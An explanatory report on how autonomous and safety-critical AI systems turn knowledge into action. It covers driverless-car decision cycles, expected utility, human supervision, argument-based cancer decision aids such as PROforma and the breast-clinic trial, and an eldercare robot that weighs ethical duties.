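# How autonomous systems turn knowledge into action when safety is at stake

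## What a system needs in order to decide and act on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that sets or pursues goals and responds to events without outside direction at each step. Examples include driverless taxis and some spacecraft, aircraft and medical programs. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (Fox and Krause, 1991) defines the term in similar words, but adds that the system must manage without outside advice. Much of the difficulty in building one lies in action selection, the step in which the system chooses what to do next, often with poor information and little time.

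Some autonomous systems are also safety-critical, meaning their failure can kill or injure people or do other serious damage. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, includes aircraft flight controls, radiation therapy machines and train brakes among them. Engineers look for hazards, which are states of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and estimate the risk from how often the harm would occur and how severe it would be. They call the system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates. That level varies with time and setting; the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than airline passengers do today. Established industries set a demanding example. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average,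 before being in a fatal accident.

### From observation to action

Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a main road, and its camera software cannot identify an object in its lane 100 metres ahead. This example, from the National Academies study, can illustrate every stage of decision-making that *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) sets out for any decision maker, human or artificial.

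The system forms beliefs from observations, such as camera and radar readings. A belief is what the system currently takes to be true of its particular situation, for example that a stationary object of unknown type lies ahead in the lane. The term does not imply consciousness, and a belief may be just a few numbers in memory. Knowledge is what the system holds about the world in general, such as that plastic bags weigh little and that people can move by themselves. Either can be wrong while the other is right, so a car with excellent knowledge about pedestrians may still hit one because it believes the person is a bag.

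The belief leads the system to form a goal, here to get past the object without hitting it. The system then considers its options for meeting that goal, which are to keep speed, slow down, change lanes or stop. It compares them, perhaps by calculation or by counting reasons for and against each. It then commits, which means it accepts a conclusion or adopts a plan. Fox and colleagues propose that commitment makes sense when no further information would change the system's preference, or when the drawbacks of getting more information would outweigh those of a wrong decision.

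The car can easily get more information about an object it has not recognised. The National Academies committee would have it slow down and move closer, since the vision system may recognise the object at shorter range, and at night it could turn up its headlights. Gentle braking is then both a precaution and a way to learn more about the object.

Once the brakes act, the system starts monitoring by checking new observations against the beliefs behind its plan. If the object gets up and walks, the system has to drop the plan and start again. Fox and colleagues add learning as a last stage, in which experience changes the knowledge available for the next decision. Belief-desire-intention programs hold beliefs, goals and plans as separate items in memory, but many other systems separate them less clearly.

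Safety engineers often use a coarser version of the cycle. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, reduce it to sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and they analyse the first two steps for different faults than the last two. A dangerous decision can result from an error in the system's picture of the world, or from bad decision-making even when that picture is perfect. An investigator who knows only that a car failed to brake cannot yet tell which fault was responsible, and the two require very different repairs.

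### Four forms of knowledge

Designers can store knowledge as explicit rules, models of how things work, precomputed tables or learned weights. This choice largely determines what an outsider can later find out about the system.

Explicit rules have the form "if this, then that". In one example from Fox and colleagues, if an elderly patient has indigestion, then gastric ulcer is a possible diagnosis. A doctor with no training in programming can read and dispute such a rule, and can trace a conclusion back to the rules behind it. Gaps are much harder to find, because a reader sees only the rules that someone wrote. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, recalls that the hand-written AI programs of earlier decades tended to fail on cases their programmers had not anticipated. Rules in a large set also interact in ways that are hard to see from any single rule.

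A model describes how things work, and a separate program, called a solver, works out what follows. In a simple model of braking, stopping distance equals the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the same formula gives 80 metres, so wet roads need no separate rule. An inspector can read the model's assumptions and see the predicted consequences of each option, but reading the model does not show whether the assumptions match the road or which plan the solver will produce. Solvers can also be slow. Geffner notes that, for all the standard types of planning model, the worst-case time for a complete search grows at least exponentially with the number of variables.

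Precomputed tables avoid that delay. Engineers run the solver in advance and store its answers as a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can represent. On the road, the system only has to look up the entry, which is fast and repeatable. A program can also check every entry for forbidden actions. But an entry that reads "brake" doesn't include the reason for braking, which is found only in the model the engineers used to compute the table. The table also quickly becomes too large for anyone to read through, since six variables with ten values each already make a million entries.

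Learned weights are the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network that a training program adjusts to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. An inspector can study the examples and the test scores but learns little from the weights themselves. The National Academies committee considers it impossible at present to find gaps and errors in a large network by looking inside. Researchers find faults by observing how a network behaves. They found that one network for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. Another labelled a school bus correctly, but labelled it an ostrich after someone altered the image too slightly for the eye to see.

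Systems that people can inspect are often slower. Geffner compares a planner and a neural network that played Atari video games about equally well. The network reacted at once, but only after a great deal of training. The planner needed no training, but one version took half a second over each move, long enough for the car in the example to travel ten metres. Real vehicles combine both approaches. A typical design in the National Academies study feeds the output of eight separate vision components into planning software that may be learned or conventional, so whether people can inspect the system has to be judged separately for each part.

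### Expected utility

Decision theory has a standard rule for the step of choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action as a weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and U(o), the utility, is a number for how good that outcome is. The rule is to multiply P(o | a) by U(o) for each possible outcome, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total.

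This example uses invented numbers to compare two of the car's options, slowing down and keeping its speed. Slowing down always causes a short delay, with a utility of −1, and avoids a collision whatever the object is. Keeping speed has a utility of 0 if the object is harmless, but if it is solid or a person, the car hits it, with a utility of −1,000. The probability that the object is solid or a person is 0.02.

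- EU(slow down) = 1 × (−1) = −1
- EU(keep speed) = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20

The car should slow down. If the utility of a collision is changed to −40, however, keeping speed has an expected utility of −0.8 and becomes the better choice, even though a collision is still by far the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example of a walker and an umbrella to show that two sets of utilities can rank the outcomes identically and recommend opposite actions. Designers therefore have to specify how many times worse a collision is than a delay, and any figure they choose will be open to objection.

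The probabilities are no easier to get right. With a collision valued at −1,000, the two actions have equal expected value when the chance of a dangerous object is one in a thousand. Suppose the vision system puts the chance at 0.0005 when such objects turn out to be dangerous 0.002 of the time. It computes an expected value of −0.5 for keeping speed and keeps speed, but the correct value, −2, would have favored the other action. Engineers would need thousands of comparable encounters to catch an error of that size, and dangerous objects in the road are rare. Medicine has the same problem. Fox and Krause regard probabilities based on observed frequencies as impractical for general decision making, and they find it unclear what people are doing when they give subjective estimates instead.

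Utilities raise a further problem because one number has to represent several kinds of good. Fox and Krause compare a drug treatment that is painless, cheap and possible at home with surgery that has a higher success rate but may leave the patient with a worse quality of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that are difficult to compare among the main challenges to expected utility, along with imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. In the car's case, if the evidence supports only a probability range from 0.0005 to 0.005, the tie point lies inside that range and the formula gives no single answer.

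Experts do not seem to work this way either. Fox and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire fighters and other experienced practitioners and concluded that they did not compare options on a common set of measures or produce probabilities and utilities. That is evidence about how people decide, but it doesn't settle how a machine should. Using the formula does at least require designers to state openly how much weight they give to delay and to injury.

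### Approval, watching and no supervision

A person may approve each action before it happens, may watch and be able to intervene, or may be absent.

Under approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. A mistake does no harm if the person catches it, and the person brings knowledge that the system lacks. Fox and Krause observe that designers of decision aids could leave a good deal out of their theories because knowledgeable users would supervise the process critically. This protection depends on users having their own grounds for judging the recommendations. Someone who sees only the recommendations, two hundred of them a day, adds little beyond formal approval.

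When the person only watches, the system acts unless stopped, and the first thing lost is time to intervene. At 72 km/h, the car covers 100 metres in five seconds. It needs the last 40 metres to brake, so the person has three seconds to look up, understand the scene and react. On the wet road, the person has one second. The person can now correct only the mistakes they notice soon enough. Supervision means that a person is watching and has the ability and time to stop or correct the system, so a driver in the seat who cannot react in time does not provide it.

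This problem arises partway up the scale that the car industry uses for automation. At Level 2 the driver must stay engaged while the car steers and controls its speed. At Level 3 the driver may disengage but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no human help within stated conditions, such as dry motorways by day. McDermid and colleagues think that shared control around Levels 2 and 3 may carry higher risks than Levels 4 and 5, because people supervise automation poorly and handovers are difficult. They give no accident figures for this judgement, but the arithmetic above supports it.

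A system that runs with nobody watching loses its remaining error correction and its second source of knowledge. McDermid and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental difficulty in assuring autonomous systems. A person asked to drive from York to London uses their understanding of the world to fill in countless unstated details. Machines lack that understanding, so designers must supply some substitute in advance. Designers also need to provide a fallback action, such as stopping or calling a person, for when the system cannot safely continue. The system has to detect when that happens, and the detector may itself be a learned component that makes mistakes.

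Unsupervised operation can work well where engineers control the surroundings. McDermid and colleagues give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers restrict access to the tracks and signals govern the traffic, whereas public roads lack such controls.

### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

Learned components are attractive because they cope with surroundings too varied for anyone to describe in rules, but they fall well short of what safety engineers normally demand. The best accuracy the National Academies committee cites on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, is 97.0 percent, or three errors in a hundred. That error rate is 30 million times the one in a billion that the committee gives as a common requirement for safety-critical systems.

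The comparison is loose, since most mislabeled photographs would endanger nobody. The committee's answer is still to build a safe system from fallible parts, for example by adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to the cameras. If two detectors each missed 3 percent of objects, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same object 0.09 percent of the time. With six such detectors, the chance that all would miss it would be below one in a billion. But the misses may not be independent, because heavy rain or an oddly shaped object can make several sensors fail at once.

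Average accuracy is also the wrong measure. Training usually minimises the average error, which rewards a network for doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. If one image in ten thousand shows a person lying in the road, a network that gets every such image wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. The National Academies committee proposes that engineers catalogue driving situations and set a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where mistakes do more harm. It also wants learned components to report their uncertainty accurately, so that when a component gives a pedestrian's likely destinations with 99 percent confidence, it is right 99 percent of the time.

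Safety engineers traditionally write a specification of what each component must do, then verify the component against it. For a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification, and they never cover every case. A medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients may do worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright. The committee's first finding is that safety engineers and machine-learning researchers have different methods, standards and cultures. The committee criticises machine-learning researchers for seeming ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and it declines to advocate broad public trust in the resulting systems.

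The study describes practice at the end of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. But better average scores alone do not provide the missing guarantees. In March 2026, the New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research organisation, still judged machine learning difficult or impossible to integrate into safety-critical applications.

In many industries, engineers must justify a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Learned components leave a gap in that argument because a network tends to learn only the features its training task required. It may therefore fail to identify a new kind of object as new if the object differs in some other respect. Engineers can test the network on held-back unfamiliar objects, but the results are informative only if those objects resemble the new ones the system will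 encounter in use. The National Academies committee points out that nobody can check this assumption before the system goes into use.

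## A cancer clinic's decision system that weighs arguments

At a "triple assessment" clinic, a woman with a breast lump or another worrying symptom has a physical examination, imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy in a single visit. The staff must decide how high her inherited risk of cancer is, which scans to order, what kind of biopsy to take and whether she can go home. By 2006 a group at the charity Cancer Research UK had built a program to advise on all four decisions. The program lists the arguments for and against each option, with the medical evidence behind each argument, and marks the options it recommends, all without computing expected utilities.

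### Why Fox's group turned to arguments

John Fox, who led the group, trained as a psychologist and then worked in the United States with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI. *Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) reports that in 1981 he persuaded the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, later part of Cancer Research UK, to turn his programming group into a research laboratory. Fox recalls in *The CREDO stack* that his early experiments suggested qualitative reasoning describes human decisions at least as well as numerical models do. The group's first medical programs used if-then rules. One of them became a package that sold well for commercial uses but was less effective in medicine. Critics also thought such programs were ad hoc, whereas numerical decision theory was based on axioms.

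Fox and Krause set out their alternative in 1991. They doubt that anyone can supply good probabilities and utilities, and they object that numerical decision theory covers too little of the decision process. Before anyone can calculate an expected utility, someone must have noticed a problem, listed the options and worked out which evidence matters. For example, even an error-free calculation cannot lead to a cancer diagnosis if nobody listed cancer as a possibility.

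They also argue that exact numbers often add little accuracy. Their main evidence is a 1980 study in which Fox and two co-workers compared two programs, using the records of about 400 patients whom doctors had reliably diagnosed with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program calculated the probability of each disease from the symptoms with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The other applied rules such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer", which contain no figures for how often a symptom and a disease occur together. Both programs diagnosed about 70 percent of patients correctly, and the rule-based program used only half the available symptom data.

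Fox and Krause note that diagnosis from a patient's history alone is often much less accurate than 70 percent. The Bayesian program was simple, so a better one might have scored higher. Overall accuracy also counts a missed cancer the same as a missed minor complaint. In a 1991 simulation that Fox and Krause cite in their support, T. Chard found that a purely symbolic system and a probabilistic one behaved differently only for uncommon diagnoses, those with a prior probability of 3 percent or less. He concluded that the symbolic system would be at no disadvantage as long as it could detect the less common conditions. That requirement is important in a safety-critical setting because a rare disease can be fatal.

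An autonomous system has no human user to take those early steps for it, so Fox and Krause require it to recognise for itself that a decision is needed. They define an autonomous decision maker as one that can pose and resolve questions about the state of its surroundings, or about which actions would achieve its goals. Their example is HOMER, a simulated submarine that sets out to collect a package from a pier but has a large ship in its way. HOMER has to notice the ship, work out how it affects the journey and make a new plan.

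The proposed trigger for a medical decision is an abnormal observation whose cause is unknown to the system. The system then needs to make a diagnosis, and it can stop once it can confirm the cause. This trigger depends on the system's knowledge of what is abnormal, so a symptom that nobody has listed as abnormal will not start a decision.

### What an argument contains

Fox and Krause write an argument as

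KB ⊢ (P, S, G)

KB is the knowledge base, and ⊢ means that the system can derive what is written to its right from the knowledge base. P is the proposition at issue. S is a sign for how the argument bears on P. G is the grounds, which are the facts used and the knowledge that connects them to P. In the rule about elderly patients, P is "the patient has cancer", S is "supported", and G contains the patient's age, the weight loss and the rule itself.

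In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A large body of medical knowledge will probably contain contradictions, because a theory of how a disease develops may disagree with the statistics on who gets it. Fox and Krause therefore keep such theories separate and let the system draw arguments from each. Two arguments about the same proposition count as distinct if they differ in sign or in grounds. The system can then hold reasons for and against cancer without concluding both that the patient has it and that she does not.

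In the simplest version, an argument can confirm, eliminate, support or oppose its proposition. Four rules then sort propositions into classes of belief:

- P is conceivable if no argument eliminates it.
- P is possible if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- P is plausible if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- P is confirmed if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

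A diagnosis with one supporting and one opposing argument is therefore possible but not plausible. A single eliminating argument overrides all others, even a confirming one, because a proposition must be conceivable before it can have any stronger status. This makes sense when the patient really cannot have the disease, but one mistaken rule or false reading can also rule out a disease, however much evidence supports it.

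The group used these signs and classes in the Oxford System of Medicine, a decision aid for general practitioners that it built in the late 1980s. Wyatt describes the system as a handful of general rules operating on many thousands of medical facts. Fox and Krause found the four classes coarse but adequate for its decisions. They argue that finer numerical distinctions give only an illusion of precision where statistics are scarce.

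### Three reasons for cancer, one for an ulcer

An invented example shows what the method does with a difficult case. A woman of 70 has stomach pain, and the system finds these arguments:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | For minus against | Class of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3 (age, weight loss, poor appetite) | 1 (a normal blood test) | +2 | Possible |
| Ulcer | 1 (pain after meals) | 0 | +1 | Plausible |

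Subtracting the number of reasons against each option from the number for it ranks cancer above the ulcer. Fox and colleagues call this the Bentham rule. Fox and Krause instead describe a ratio of pros to cons, which can't be calculated here because the ulcer has no cons. The symbolic rules rank the ulcer higher because one objection keeps cancer out of the plausible class, despite its two extra supporting reasons.

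Each method has a different weakness. A patient who eats little will lose weight, so a different author might have treated poor appetite and weight loss as one argument, making the count a tie. The symbolic rules are unaffected by such double counting, but they give a weak objection the same effect as a strong one.

Neither the count nor the word "plausible" takes account of the harm a wrong diagnosis could do. If the woman has an ulcer and her doctor suspects cancer, she undergoes an unnecessary test, but if she has cancer and her doctor treats an ulcer, she may die. Expected utility would represent that difference by assigning a large negative number to the missed cancer.

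Defenders of the method can answer that harm belongs to a separate decision. For Fox and colleagues, the system's goals affect which plans it adopts but not which beliefs it accepts. The danger of missing a cancer is not evidence that this patient has cancer, but it is a good reason to look inside her stomach with a camera before treating her for an ulcer. The arguments for the test are that cancer is possible and that a missed cancer can kill, and the arguments against it are its discomfort and cost.

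With one vote each, those four arguments cancel out, so designers need a way to make some arguments stronger than others. In *Towards a general model for argumentation services*, Fox, Black and colleagues allow two ways. Confirming and excluding arguments can override the weaker supporting and opposing ones, or each argument can be given a strength between 0 and 1. They also combine this with a method in which arguments attack one another, the approach behind the care robot in the next section. Fox and Krause had planned something similar, with separate principles for what must be done and what ought to be done. A safety rule could then make a test mandatory whenever cancer is possible, whatever the test costs.

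This brings harm into the decision, but it also brings back some of the problems with utilities. Someone has decided that a missed cancer outranks any amount of discomfort and expense, which is as much a value judgement as the utility of −1,000 in the driverless car example. If designers make many arguments overriding, those arguments will start to conflict, and if they use numbers instead, they have to work out what the numbers should be. The advantage is that a doctor can read the system's reason and dispute it.

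Patients' own values are harder to build into the system. *Delivering clinical decision support services* (Fox, Glasspool and colleagues, 2010) describes one cancer patient who would accept a poor quality of life under aggressive treatment to live longer, and another who would choose the opposite. It lists how to handle such conflicts among the open research questions for its approach.

### The domino model

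Weighing arguments is one step in the decision cycle that the driverless car illustrated. Fox's group drew the cycle as six boxes, for beliefs, goals, options, commitments, plans and actions, and called it the domino model. Each arrow stands for a kind of reasoning that uses the contents of one box to fill another. The left side of the diagram covers making decisions, and the right side covers carrying them out.

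Fox and colleagues illustrate it with a patient, Joan Smith, who is losing weight rapidly for no obvious reason. That belief gives the system the goal of finding the cause. Medical knowledge supplies several physical and psychological explanations as options. The system builds arguments for and against each, asking questions or ordering tests where it needs more information, and eventually commits to one, such as a gastric ulcer.

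This commitment is a belief, so it goes back into the first box and raises a new goal, to choose a treatment. The system repeats the process with treatments as the options and arguments about their efficacy, side effects, cost and interactions with other drugs. It then commits to a plan, which may be a single prescription or many months of care. The plan breaks down into actions, and their results come back as new beliefs, which may lead the system to change the treatment or reverse the diagnosis.

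The system records the grounds for each argument. If the laboratory withdraws a test result that supported the ulcer diagnosis, the system can trace which beliefs depended on that result and which plans depended on those beliefs. It can then reconsider them without restarting the whole case.

In a simulation from the same paper, a safety concern enters the decision process as an argument. A program for heart disease handles the case of Mrs Smith, an elderly patient with chest pain. It infers a possible heart attack and adopts the goals of relieving pain and preventing blood clots. It finds that aspirin and clopidogrel would each serve both goals and are easy to obtain, and it prefers aspirin because aspirin is also cheap. Because a heart attack is dangerous, the program marks the decision as provisional, and a rule then makes it consult a second program that specialises in drug safety.

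The second program applies a general pattern: if a treatment worsens a condition the patient has, this is an argument against the treatment. Its knowledge base records that aspirin worsens gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. It requests Mrs Smith's records, finds that she has gastritis, and recommends clopidogrel. The first program requests the reasons, adds the objection to its own arguments and changes its preference.

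Fox and colleagues do not intend the example to be medically realistic, but it shows the value of the provisional step. The first program had no argument of its own against aspirin and requested advice only because the situation was dangerous. The example also shows a problem with weighting all arguments equally. With only the reasons the paper lists, the gastritis objection would cancel out aspirin's low price and leave the two drugs tied, so the switch to clopidogrel must depend on details the paper omits.

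### Turning the model into a programming language

PROforma, the language that Fox's group developed from the domino model, has four kinds of task. An enquiry obtains information from a person, a database or an instrument. A decision contains options, patterns for building arguments about them, and rules for choosing. An action affects something outside the program, for instance by sending a message or placing an order. A plan groups other tasks, including smaller plans, and controls when they run.

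Authors draw these tasks as a network of shapes joined by arrows. An arrow from an enquiry to a decision means the data must be collected before the decision is made. Fox reports that clinicians can design and test such networks themselves, and that general practitioners in New Zealand and a symptom-checking service of the UK's National Health Service routinely used PROforma programs.

An option in a PROforma decision may include a rule for when the program should recommend it. If the operator sets the program to run autonomously, the same rule makes the program commit to the option without human approval. Changing this setting can thus turn an adviser into an autonomous system without changing its knowledge or arguments, but it removes the person who might have objected. The absence of that person also matters for the AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah.

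PROforma falls short of the autonomy that Fox and Krause had in mind. Fox and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that the programs that run it could only retrieve options from a stored knowledge base and could not generate new ones. The language did not support learning and had no specific support for monitoring, though an author could build monitoring from its general features.

### The breast-clinic trial

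In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006) tested the triple assessment program, which they had written in PROforma. Its knowledge base contained 125 arguments and facts from published guidelines. Four senior consultants, in surgery, radiology, pathology and genetics, checked that the program represented the guidelines accurately. The researchers prepared 15 test cases, in three sets of five, adapted from those of real patients at Guy's Hospital in London.

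Of the 36 breast clinicians the researchers approached, 24 took part. Each took one set of simulated patients through the four decisions with the program's advice switched on, and a different set with it switched off. The researchers balanced the order so that practice would not favour either condition, and used each set equally often with and without advice. With advice on, the screen showed green ticks beside recommended options and red crosses beside the others, and the clinician could open the arguments and follow links to the evidence. With advice off, the screen showed the same patient data and options without any recommendation.

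The researchers then compared every decision with what the consultants recommended. A "journey" is one patient taken through all four decisions by one clinician.

| Journeys with at least one | Advice off | Advice on |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation of any kind | 60 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Potentially critical deviation | 16 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Potentially critical deviation after which the patient went home | 10 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

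Most deviations were minor, such as an unnecessary referral, but the potentially critical ones could have harmed the patient. In some of these, the clinician did not order a biopsy when the examination found a local abnormality but the scans looked normal, or did not repeat a biopsy after an inconclusive result. The last row of the table matters most, because other members of the team are unlikely to spot the mistake once the patient has gone home. All three differences are too large to be explained by chance.

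The patients, however, were simulated on a computer. This may have made the advice look less useful than it would be in practice, because even with advice off, the program showed all the relevant data and made the clinician take every decision, neither of which happens in a busy clinic. On the other hand, the volunteers were probably more comfortable with computers than most of their colleagues. Patkar and colleagues regard the results as indicative until someone runs a full randomised trial.

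A more serious limit is that the program had a perfect score before the trial began. The 125 arguments in its knowledge base reproduced the consultants' recommendations on every decision in the 15 cases, and the researchers marked the clinicians against those same recommendations. The score covers only 60 decisions, four per case, so it is weak evidence of how the program would handle a new patient. The trial measured whether clinicians follow good advice, and they mostly did.

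The clinicians could also override the program at any time. Its advice always agreed with the marking scheme, so the 16 journeys with deviations were apparently cases in which a clinician rejected a correct recommendation. Overriding could therefore only make decisions worse in this trial, but in a real clinic it also protects against bad advice. Because the program gave no bad advice, the trial could not show how often clinicians would have caught it. The trial also does not support letting the program decide alone, even though the program would have made no deviations on these 15 cases.

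The wider evidence on such programs is mixed. *PROforma guidelines and care pathways* (Fox, Patkar and colleagues, 2006) reviews eight PROforma systems with quantitative results, all positive. In one, doctors adjusting drug doses for children with leukaemia departed from the treatment protocol on 37 percent of occasions without support and never with it, though this test, too, used past cases. Fox and colleagues calculate that eight out of eight positive results would occur by chance less than once in 250 times. That calculation assumes that trials with disappointing results were just as likely to be published.

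A broader review of 100 trials by Garg and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues summarise in their 2010 paper, is less encouraging. Of 41 systems that issued alerts and reminders, 30 showed significant clinical benefits. Only two of the seven systems that helped to frame and make decisions, as the breast-clinic program does, showed such benefits. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the fact that developers are still learning how to build the more complex systems.

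Even small error rates matter when a patient's care involves many decisions. The group counted about 65 points between a woman's first symptoms and the end of her follow-up at which a wrong decision could harm her. Only four of these are in triple assessment. If each decision had an independent 1 percent chance of error, 52 percent of women would complete all 65 without one. At 5 percent, fewer than 4 percent would. Again assuming independence, the 16 journeys that deviated with advice switched on correspond to an error rate of about 3.5 percent per decision. At that rate, about one woman in ten would complete the pathway without a deviation, although most deviations would be minor.

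### Safety rules in "Safe and Sound"

Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, point out that a well-built system working as its designers intended can still give bad advice, for example when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions. The danger is especially great in cancer treatment because many of the drugs are toxic and the plans are long and complicated.

Fox's colleagues therefore studied how cancer specialists manage risk. Before building a decision aid called OaSiS, Hammond, Harris and colleagues carried out a safety review of oncology protocols, the detailed plans for clinical trials of cancer treatments. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* reports that measures to prevent, detect and relieve adverse events feature prominently in these protocols. Peter Hammond examined more than 50 protocols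 for treatments that might interact dangerously, and expressed the principles for managing those interactions as general rules in logic. The rules became part of the approach that Fox and Das (2000) proposed in *Safe and sound*, a book on AI in hazardous settings.

One of Hammond's rules is that a treatment plan should reverse the order of two actions if doing the first before the second causes a hazardous effect. Suppose drug A temporarily weakens the kidneys, and drug B leaves the body through the kidneys. Giving A first would let B build up to a toxic level, so A should come after B.

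The rule covers any pair of actions for which the knowledge base records a dangerous effect, because it doesn't name a specific drug, organ or disease. That includes pairs that no protocol author considered together. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a later project that aimed to combine the domino model with such "safety axioms" to deal with unforeseeable hazards. The axioms can deal with unforeseen combinations of known effects, but the rule does nothing if nobody has recorded that drug A weakens the kidneys.

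Taken alone, the rule can also produce a contradiction. If giving B before A is dangerous too, the rule requires A to come after B and B to come after A. The system then needs another rule, perhaps to drop one of the drugs or to call a doctor.

Fox and Thomson propose building such checks into a "guardian" function that runs while the system is in use. The guardian would flag unusual or possibly harmful events, and intervene if a decision looked inappropriate or nobody had acted on a hazard. Fox calls this active safety management. But a guardian that relies on the same knowledge base as the main program will make the same mistakes. The drug-safety program in the aspirin simulation was useful because it had specialist knowledge that the first program lacked.

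Even with the guardian, designers would still have to address safety in advance. Fox and Thomson would have them begin with a hazard analysis and assign the system to one of four risk levels. These range from systems whose advice could cause significant, avoidable harm down to those with no identifiable effect on patients' health. Each hazard creates an obligation that the design must meet, and tests must show that it does. A safety case then records the hazards, the design choices and the arguments that those choices are sufficient. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, since excessive demands could discourage companies from developing useful systems.

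### Why suppliers did not take it up

Little of this reached the market. Fox gave his explanation in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *John Fox on AI safety*. In the early 1990s he had set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) to design autonomous systems at least as trustworthy as competent people doing comparable work. He expected AI developers to accept the same duty of care as makers of drugs and medical equipment, who must show that a product is safe and effective before they can sell it.

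He came to think this naive. He told Muehlhauser that the companies that made commercial tools from AI research concentrated on getting and keeping customers, and that "safety always takes a back seat". Proving that a product is safe is expensive and may reveal that it is less effective than its maker claims. He also blamed the confidence of software developers, who tend to believe that the worst case will not happen or that someone else will deal with it if it does. Drug companies fulfil their duty of care because governments regulate them firmly, and Fox concluded that AI companies would probably need similar regulation.

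Fox knew the business because he had co-founded three medical AI companies. One of them, InferMed, sold a commercial version of PROforma. But he named no company that had rejected active safety management and gave no figures for its cost, so his explanation remains an informed opinion. Lack of skill may have been another cause. In 2003 he and Thomson had warned that the most rigorous engineering methods were difficult and that few people could use them. PROforma's lack of specific support for monitoring must also have made adoption harder, since any company that wanted a guardian would have had to build its own.

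The courts had put no pressure on suppliers. Fox and Thomson found no case, in the United States, Europe or elsewhere, that settled who is responsible when a decision aid gives bad advice. Many suppliers relied on disclaimers. Fox and Thomson obtained a legal opinion that disclaimers offer limited protection, and that a court would almost certainly find that suppliers owe a duty of care to patients and to the clinicians who use the system in good faith.

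Fox did not think regulation would be enough for every kind of system. He told Muehlhauser that standard safety engineering was probably adequate for simple household and hospital robots, which can do only a few things. But a system with general medical intelligence would face hazards that its designers could not anticipate, and he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee its safety.

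## A care robot that justifies its choices by formal argument

Even simple household robots, for which Fox thought ordinary safety engineering was adequate, can face ethical choices. If an elderly patient refuses her medicine, doing nothing may let her come to harm, but calling a nurse at once overrides her decision. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson designed a robot for such cases. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report building it in simulation and as a physical machine. The robot could choose an action but could not explain its choice, so Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, restated its decisions as formal arguments.

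### Six actions and seven duties

The robot can charge its battery, bring the patient her medicine and remind her to take it, or engage her if she has not moved for some time. It can also warn her that it will notify a human overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a waiting position to seek a new task. Ten true-or-false perceptions, including "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning", describe its situation.

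In the main example from Liao and colleagues, it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has reminded her, she has refused, and the robot's battery is full. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, uses these perceptions to score each action on each of seven duties, from 2 (satisfies the duty well) to −2 (violates it badly). A program learned the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. The table omits two duties, to minimise non-interaction and to prevent persistent immobility, because every action scores zero on them in this example.

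| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot compares actions two at a time, using a "principle" made of ten clauses. For each of the seven duties, a clause sets a minimum for the first action's score minus the second's. The first action is preferable if the differences meet all seven minimums in at least one clause. Adding up each row would leave charging, warning and seeking a task tied at −1.

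Clause seven, for example, requires the first action to be at least 1 point better at minimising harm and no worse at preventing immobility. The action may be up to 1 point worse on commitments and 2 points worse on doing good, with no effective limit on how much worse it may be on readiness, non-interaction or autonomy. Warning meets clause seven against charging because it is 2 points better at minimising harm and 1 point worse on both readiness and autonomy. Warning also beats notifying under clause five, because the two differ only in how badly they violate autonomy. The robot therefore warns the patient.

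### Learning the principle from ethicists

The ten clauses came from GenEth, a program that learns principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Anderson and Anderson (2014) use the example of a car that can take control from its driver to show how the program works.

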